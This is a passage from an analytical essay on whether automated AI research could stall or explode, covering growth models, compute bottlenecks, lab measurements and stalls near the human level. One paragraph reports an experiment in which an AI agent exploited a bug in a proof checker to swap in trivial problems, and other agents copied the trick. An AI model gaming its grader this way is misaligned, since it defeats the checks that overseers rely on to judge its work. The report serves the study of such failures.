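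For example, suppose that f is only 0.05 between A = 2 and A = 2.5. That band is 0.5 wide, so crossing it takes 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 years, however fast growth is on either side. In the explosive case from the table, AI would cross it in about ten weeks without the slowdown. With the slowdown, AI reaches level 2 after eight months, takes ten years to reach 2.5, and explodes just over four years after that. If f were zero anywhere in the band, AI would never get past that point.

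An r above 1 therefore does not rule out a stall. A company that measured its progress up to A = 1.9 would correctly find that r was 1.2, but the measurement would not reveal the slow band just ahead. Ord similarly concludes from his mathematics that, without strong assumptions about f, the returns to research over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Eth and Davidson's estimates have the same limitation because they average over past progress.

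The formula doesn't show that a slow band exists, either. AI can improve through new designs, better data or better training methods, and f falls nearly to zero only if all of them fail at once. The example also assumes the second premise of the stall argument, because it keeps the speed inside the band at 0.05 no matter how many automated researchers are searching for a way forward.

If extra research does help, the stall is shorter. Automated researchers might keep getting cheaper during a stall even if they don't become more capable, so suppose that research effort doubles every year. If the speed inside the band rises in proportion to effort, AI crosses it in three years instead of ten. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work (λ = 0.6), the crossing takes about four years.

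### How long one round of improvement takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI companies improve their models in rounds. In each round, an AI helps design a successor, which can start work on the next model only after the company has trained and tested it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that modellers have neglected it.

He illustrates its importance with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. Each doubling makes the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long, and computing speed reaches infinity after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, they stop getting shorter after the fourth. Computers then become 16 times faster each year, but their speed never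 reaches infinity.

Ord proves that, however large the improvement in each round, growth can't reach infinity on a definite date unless the time each round takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He considers such rapid shrinking very unlikely. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. AI can revise the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

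Ord thinks an explosion would therefore be more likely to go through several phases. Growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off. The laws of physics might set the final limit, but Ord also lists limits that growth could reach sooner, including those of neural networks, the available training data, or the AI that started the process. An explosion that hit one of these limits early would look much like the stall that sceptics expect.

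A minimum generation time only limits the speed of growth, so it doesn't cause a stall by itself, but it could make one longer. Suppose researchers need 20 large training runs to find a missing idea, and each run depends on the result of the one before. If a run takes three months, the search takes five years, no matter how many researchers work on it. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can shorten their runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. The same 20 runs would then take 20 months.

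### Can thinking replace experiments?

Automated researchers need compute for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. If extra thinking can replace experiments, a company with a fixed supply of chips could still speed up its research. Otherwise, the researchers will end up waiting for results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other, based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two. Labour and compute are substitutes if this number is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one does little good without more of the other.

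The results contradict each other. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers simply need compute, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which means thinking could replace experiments quite easily. When they assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

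The two estimates differ because compute got cheaper while the largest models got bigger. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they wanted compute for its own sake, they were replacing labour with something that had become cheap. If they wanted large experiments, each one had become more expensive relative to wages, and they kept paying because they couldn't manage without them.

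The difference matters a lot for automated research. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and a company adds research labour but no compute for experiments.

| Increase in labour | Research output, elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.6-fold | 1.8-fold | No change |
| 1,000-fold | 330-fold | 2-fold | No change |

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That ratio may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024. The result for large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over the years, though its exact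 value wouldn't matter much if it stayed the same.

Eth and Davidson suggest that automated researchers could get more out of the same chips by planning experiments more carefully, stopping failing ones early and extrapolating from small models to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But small tests can miss ideas that work only at large scale.

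The chip supply probably won't stay fixed, either. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Companies that stopped making their models larger during a stall could use the new chips to run more experiments at the existing size. But factories and power stations take time to build, so the extra compute would arrive more slowly than the extra researchers.

### Can many cheap researchers replace a few better ones?

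The growth equation also assumes that enough ordinary researchers can do the work of an exceptional one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model divides AI research into tasks AI can do and tasks people still have to do. Efficiency gains reduce the computing power AI needs for the tasks it can already do, while capability gains increase the share of tasks it can do. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff, both efficiency and capability have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same number of chips over more work.

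The model gives an upper limit on how much cheap AI labour can help. If α is the share of tasks that AI can do, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by no more than:

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which makes the outer exponent about 2.6. The limit is then about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another at all, σ is 0, and those limits are only twofold and tenfold.

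If automated researchers never learned to choose promising new directions, people could do that part of the work, which weakens the stall argument somewhat. As long as choosing directions made up only a tenth of research, cheap AI labour could still multiply output at least tenfold. But that multiplier would have a fixed limit, while ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would eventually slow.

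Tadepalli then estimates whether recent progress is fast enough. He calculates a return for efficiency (1.07 in his baseline) and one for capability (3.45), both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. When he varies his assumptions at random within the ranges that published evidence suggests, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor.

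The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases. This suggests that progress is more likely to be held back by AI labour not getting cheaper fast enough than by AI failing to learn the remaining tasks, which is nearly the opposite of what the stall argument predicts. However, the capability figure is based on METR's time horizons, so a task counts as hard in the model only if it takes people a long time. An insight that took its discoverer one afternoon would count as easy, even if nobody else would have had it.

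If an AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, Tadepalli's model would treat this only as greater efficiency on that task. Within a single task, a large enough number of less capable workers could therefore still replace a better one, which is the assumption he set out to avoid. He also leaves out compute for experiments, so the model can't show whether a compute shortage would prevent an explosion.

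### What AI companies have measured so far

By 2026 AI was clearly contributing to its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is speeding up the company's work but cannot yet design its own successor without people. It is harder to determine whether this feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to make a rough estimate of whether AI that does AI research could sustain its own improvement. They assumed that doubling research effort roughly doubles the efficiency of AI software, which by their figures adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the improvement to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that each point has increased research effort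 by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure has been rising.

Over the 16 points that separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5, a return of 9% per point multiplies research productivity by about four, while 15% would multiply it by more than nine.

But the threshold depends on very uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. If the true figure were a tenth, which is Ho's best guess, then with all else equal the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold should be higher. In a note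 published by METR (2026), two of these researchers called the estimates "very loose".

Engineers' own reports are weak evidence too, because writing code faster doesn't necessarily speed up discoveries by the same amount. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview.

Figures on use have the same weakness. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use, which rose in value from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, which Willison guesses is when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers found the model worth using, but not how much it sped up their research.

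Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its model research is done by AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Favaro and Wright (2026) divided this research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, where "led" means that it did the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and has not published them for individual tasks.

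If 26% is taken as the share of tasks that AI can do, then in Tadepalli's model even free and unlimited AI labour on those tasks would multiply Anthropic's research output by at most about 2.2. The calculation is crude because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. At a share of 50%, the limit would rise to about sixfold, so the next year or two of this index could be very informative. A share that levelled off well below 100% would be a warning sign of a stall.

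The evidence on Anthropic's overall pace is broadly consistent with a limit of this size. In its September 2026 system card, the company said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR estimated a twofold speed-up, but with a wide margin of error, so the two findings may not conflict. Even a clear doubling would not be an explosion unless the pace kept increasing.

If Naam is right that time horizons on real research work at OpenAI have grown much more slowly than forecasts implied, Tadepalli's return for capability would fall in proportion. His baseline is 3.45, so the return would fall below 1 only if horizons on real work grew less than about 30% as fast as METR's. Naam's figures might therefore point to a later explosion without ruling one out. They also suggest that OpenAI's much heavier use of AI has not yet brought a similar jump in what the AI can do alone.

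The current pace of progress may not reveal whether the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, like the reproduction number for infections, that measures whether each improvement leads to a larger or smaller one in the next generation of AI. The paper shows that this number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

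A real acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with parts of research where it can easily check its results, such as making existing software run faster. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the compute used by that process, training would still need half as much compute as before. Progress would speed up, then slow down until someone found a way to improve the other process.

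## Why would a stall fall just above the human level?

If AI research eventually stalls, it could do so far below human ability or far above it. For it to stall just above the human level, something would have to make the limit depend on human ability. The three main candidates are that AI learns from human writing, that people judge its work, and that AI has no example of a more capable mind to imitate.

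### What human writing can teach

In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, Steve Newman expects useful training examples to run short just as AI reaches the level of elite researchers. Language models learn largely by imitating text, and human text contains no examples of work beyond what people can do. By then the easy improvements would also be gone, and there would be too few chips to test all the AI researchers' ideas. Newman still thinks progress could continue, perhaps at double the usual pace for several years, or with self-improvement only keeping the existing pace going a bit longer.

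However, imitation can produce something better than its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on records of online chess games without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. Models trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500, as did models trained on players rated up to 1,300. A player rated 1,500 would normally score about 95% against one rated 1,000.

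The improvement works like a vote. Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in some position, and the rest are split among several bad moves, each less common than the best one. A model that copies these players exactly finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most common move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that exact copying can never beat the best player in the data, while choosing the most common move sometimes can. The model can also combine the strengths of different players, for example by learning openings from one and endgames from another.

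A vote can't correct a mistake that most voters make. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not get past that level, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of variety in its data. A language model that learned from all of science by imitation might resemble an expert in every field who never makes careless mistakes. It would be better than any one person but would still make the errors that whole professions share. Imitation is therefore one of the few mechanisms that would stop AI a little above the human level rather than at some arbitrary level.

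In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a related limit, the "abstraction barrier". The hypothesis, from co-author Alexander Lerchner, is that today's models can recombine the concepts people have invented but may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Isaac Newton. They think it would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism. If the barrier is real, individual AI systems might stay near the human level, and new concepts would arrive only as fast as experiments could test them.

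The thought experiment is a demanding test for the model, because people needed more than 200 years and many intermediate ideas to get from Newton's gravitation to Einstein's. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step from Johannes Kepler's description of planetary orbits to a law of gravity.

The hypothesis also does not easily explain a stall *above* the human level. AI research sometimes requires new concepts, which people can form. An AI system that could never form one would not match skilled researchers, however fast it wrote code. The abstraction barrier would then hold AI below the human level in one essential skill, while its other skills were already far above that level.

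### Reed's argument from practice

The most detailed case against rapid progress to superhuman AI in every field is Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed accepts that AI companies may soon automate their own research. He denies that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else, and he argues as follows:

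1. For most tasks, both people and AI models need practice before they become skilled.
2. For most of these tasks, AI companies have no data that would let a model practise.
3. Learning more from each example would not help, because for most tasks the relevant examples don't exist.
4. Simulations and artificial data can't fill the gap.

Conclusion: for most work outside programming, AI will have to learn on the job, throughout the economy.

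Reed's main evidence for the first step is that AI models have uneven abilities. They can outscore law graduates on the bar exam but are far from able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI. Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix one observed failure. If training on some tasks made models better at most others, companies would not need to add skills one at a time.

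The second step depends on the difference between a description of a task and a record of someone doing it. For programming the two are nearly the same, because the code is the work. There is no similar archive of people negotiating with a militia or persuading investors to fund a company. Reed gives the board game Dominion as an example. Claude writes convincing strategy advice for it but isn't a great player, because its training rewarded advice that looks good. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Learning more from each example, even a thousand times more, doesn't help if a company has no data on the task.

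Reed gives two reasons why simulation would fail. First, automated researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether their models were improving at the real task. According to Reed, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. So a model can raise its score without becoming more useful. Second, in an argument that comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, some information doesn't exist until millions of people have made their choices, such as whether customers will want a new product. Even a perfectly intelligent simulator couldn't supply it.

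A model that learned quickly after release might not need all this practice beforehand. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop such a model, because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

His third step is the weakest, because people often succeed at things they have never practised. A first-time founder has no earlier funding rounds to learn from, but may still raise the money by drawing on other experience. A lack of examples of one task matters much less if a model can generalise from other tasks. Reed thinks the companies have not shown that their models do this well. One reader replied that neural networks sometimes begin to generalise suddenly after long training, and nobody knows how much training that would take here.

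GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 also counts somewhat against his argument. Researchers could use games like these to compare learning methods entirely within a data centre. But the results might not carry over to tasks such as negotiation, which may not have a definite solution as a puzzle does.

Even if Reed is right, AI could go far beyond people in programming, where it gets plenty of practice, and remain worse than people at politics or weapons design, so his argument doesn't put the ceiling at the human level. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through "laborious, painful and expensive" deployment, so the delay would depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI and share their data. If customers were reluctant, AI companies could run businesses themselves. AI research is a mixed case because a computer can score many experiments within days, but the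 value of a new research direction may not be clear for years.

### Can people judge work better than their own?

A more direct reason for a ceiling near the human level is that AI needs feedback to improve, and good feedback is harder to give once AI does better work than people. Graders no longer have good human solutions to compare its work with, and human experts are too slow to check everything. Genewein and colleagues call this the "evaluation problem". If the feedback isn't good enough, further training may teach AI to exploit flaws in the grading.

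Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which this happened even in mathematics. A group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The experimenters think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call for help.

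This limit is fairly loose, because people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Mathematicians can follow proofs they would never have found, and anyone who knows the rules can see who won a chess game. People can therefore guide AI at least some way past their own ability, though how far depends on the work. An engineer can check in seconds whether new code runs faster, but a committee that chooses between two research programmes may never find out whether the one it rejected would have succeeded. The evaluation problem is thus a good reason to expect a ceiling near the human level in judgement, but not in programming.

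### Limits that apply to brains

AI research could stall just above the human level because superhuman AI would have no working example to copy. The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, and human work provides detailed examples of it. But engineers have managed without a natural example before, and aircraft speeds levelled off at many times the speed of birds.

The limits of the human brain come largely from biology. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and an adult brain has to run on about 20 watts. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, not skill at AI research. A large data centre can be far bigger than a brain and use millions of times as much power. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems.

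The brain's limited capacity to communicate may be useful. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people have to form deep, abstract ideas because they can communicate so little of what they think. A machine that can take in and send out enormous amounts of data might never need such ideas. Models trained on human text seem to learn many of our abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

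There could also be a general law that intelligence gets harder to increase at about our level. Newman suggests that a more capable mind might have to keep track of too many facts, with ever subtler connections between them. He compares this to spaceflight, since reaching orbit would be nearly impossible from a planet only moderately larger than Earth. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a slightly earlier essay from Second Thoughts, notes that computers beat people by an astronomical margin at multiplication but by a smaller one at chess, where a computer that gave up its queen could not beat the champion. At the time, computers were still far behind people in software engineering. The essay asks, without answering, whether machines' advantage naturally shrinks as work becomes more open-ended. AI has since become very good at programming, so at least part of the pattern reflected which skills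 machines had learned by then.

Research could also stall near the human level because human-level minds do the research, and perhaps any researcher finds it hard to design something smarter than itself. But AI could then stay at our level only if neither people nor human-level AI ever built anything smarter than themselves. Building such a system looks achievable, since developers can usually improve a trained system with better data, more compute or a better training method. A simulated copy of a human brain would be different, because making it more accurate would bring it closer to the original without making it smarter.

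### The record of game programs

Programs have passed the best human players in several games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level chess program to 1957, though the sources for that period are poor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2006, Rybka became the first program rated higher than any person, with 2,902 to Kasparov's 2,851.

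Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. For the strategy video game StarCraft, AI Impacts measured only the time to reach high professional level.

| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Time to cross | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
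| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years | Best program 656 rating points stronger by 2020 |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | At least 30 years | New version won 89 of 100 games against the old one within five months |
| StarCraft | 1998 | About 2019, high professional | About 21 years | Still improving in 2020 |

The chess ratings show no pause at the human level. The best program gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year between 2006 and 2020. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, and because the first period includes the climb from beginner to ordinary amateur. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, programs on ordinary computers took about 21 years to go from a rating of 1,631 in 1984, a little above the average player, to beyond the best human players by 2005.

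Programs improved by 47 points a year, so their lead over the best human was under 100 points for only about two years. If progress had stopped for good at a random moment between 1957 and 2020, the chance of it stopping in those two years would have been about 3%. A stall just above the human level would therefore be quite a coincidence unless it had a specific cause. For AI research, the range just above the human level is wider, because the work needs many skills that will pass the human level at different times.

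These histories also show that AI can take a long time to pass through the human range without stalling. In *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse*, Scott Alexander says he was convinced by the argument that AI would cross that range very quickly, until he saw Grace's data. If automated researchers improved every year but took ten years to get from competent to outstanding, many observers would probably call it a stall.

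Games are an easy case because the rules provide a perfect simulator and a clear result. The version of AlphaGo that won 89 games out of 100 started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, so human examples did not limit it. AlphaZero used the same method for chess. A neural network suggests moves, and a search looks ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The developers then train the network to suggest that move without searching, so the next search starts from better suggestions and each round produces better examples than the last.

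Language models can learn in a similar way from problems with checkable answers. A model tries a problem many times, a program picks out the correct attempts, and developers train the model on those. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse. Genewein and colleagues report that training on artificial tasks and carefully selected data has begun to use as much compute as the original training on text, or more. Newman proposed tracking how much the best models depend on human data, and by that measure one obstacle to superhuman AI is shrinking.

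It is less clear whether skill at checkable problems carries over to judgement. In METR's November tests, models kept improving at tasks with checkable results but could not design a useful new evaluation. If that gap lasts, AI may become superhuman at writing proofs and programs while choosing research directions no better than skilled people do.

### Superhuman through speed and numbers

Suppose that no AI system ever becomes much better than a skilled researcher. A company could still run 10,000 copies of a system at that level, each working 20 times as fast as a person, and get 200,000 researcher-years of work every year.

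These numbers are only an illustration, and they may be low. Newman made a rough estimate from ChatGPT's early use, assuming that 100 million people each used it for a minute a day. A company that used twice that much computing power for research could run about 140,000 human-level AI researchers at once. He thought they might do the work of about a million people, since they would work day and night without distraction.

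The copies could also work together better than people do. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems can share their memories, and identical copies can also combine the adjustments that training makes to their networks. A lesson one copy learned could then reach all 10,000 without lectures or meetings. An AI manager might also talk to every worker directly, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

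Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, those experts put in 200,000 researcher-years. The 10,000 copies would supply the same amount of labour in one year, with no new idea about how to build AI. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that a large enough population of fast human-level systems amounts to superintelligence.

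The number of copies could keep growing during a stall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, which would let the same budget run 160,000 copies after two years. Part of that fall comes from improvements in algorithms, which might also stop during a stall. Hardware improvements alone, which they put at 1.5-fold a year, would still raise the number to 22,500.

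### What speed and numbers cannot supply

Fast thinking doesn't shorten a training run, so copies of a human-level AI would still have to wait for their experiments. If they thought 20 times as fast as a person, a three-month run would be like a five-year wait, though they could use that time to analyse old data and plan.

Running more copies of a human-level AI doesn't add judgement that none of them has. The copies probably share the same blind spots, so a vote among 10,000 of them may be little better than one opinion. Different people make more varied mistakes, but even a large group of them can't always match one person with better judgement. In 1999, Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with the help of several young experts. Kasparov won, though the group held out for four months, far longer than most of them could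 have managed alone.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in kind. To show that speed can't replace every missing ability, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at any human insight.

The comparison with dogs is less convincing for human-level AI. Human minds have already produced calculus, the theory of natural selection and the transformer. An AI system that matched skilled researchers should also produce new concepts occasionally, and 200,000 researcher-years should yield more of them than 10,000. Vinge's point applies fully only to ideas that no human-level mind could reach in any amount of time. Nobody knows whether building better AI requires such an idea. If it requires only an idea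 that people could find but rarely do, running more copies faster should help, unless all the copies overlook it.

AI systems could therefore stall in quality while being superhuman in speed and numbers. The best single system might improve little for years while a company's many copies of it outperformed every human organisation at work that can be split into many parts, such as checking software or searching the scientific literature. The copies would still not be fully superhuman if they were no better than a good human team at work that depends on one difficult judgement. Outsiders might not notice such a stall for a long time, because the number of new programs, proofs and papers would keep rising even if none of them was deeper than before.
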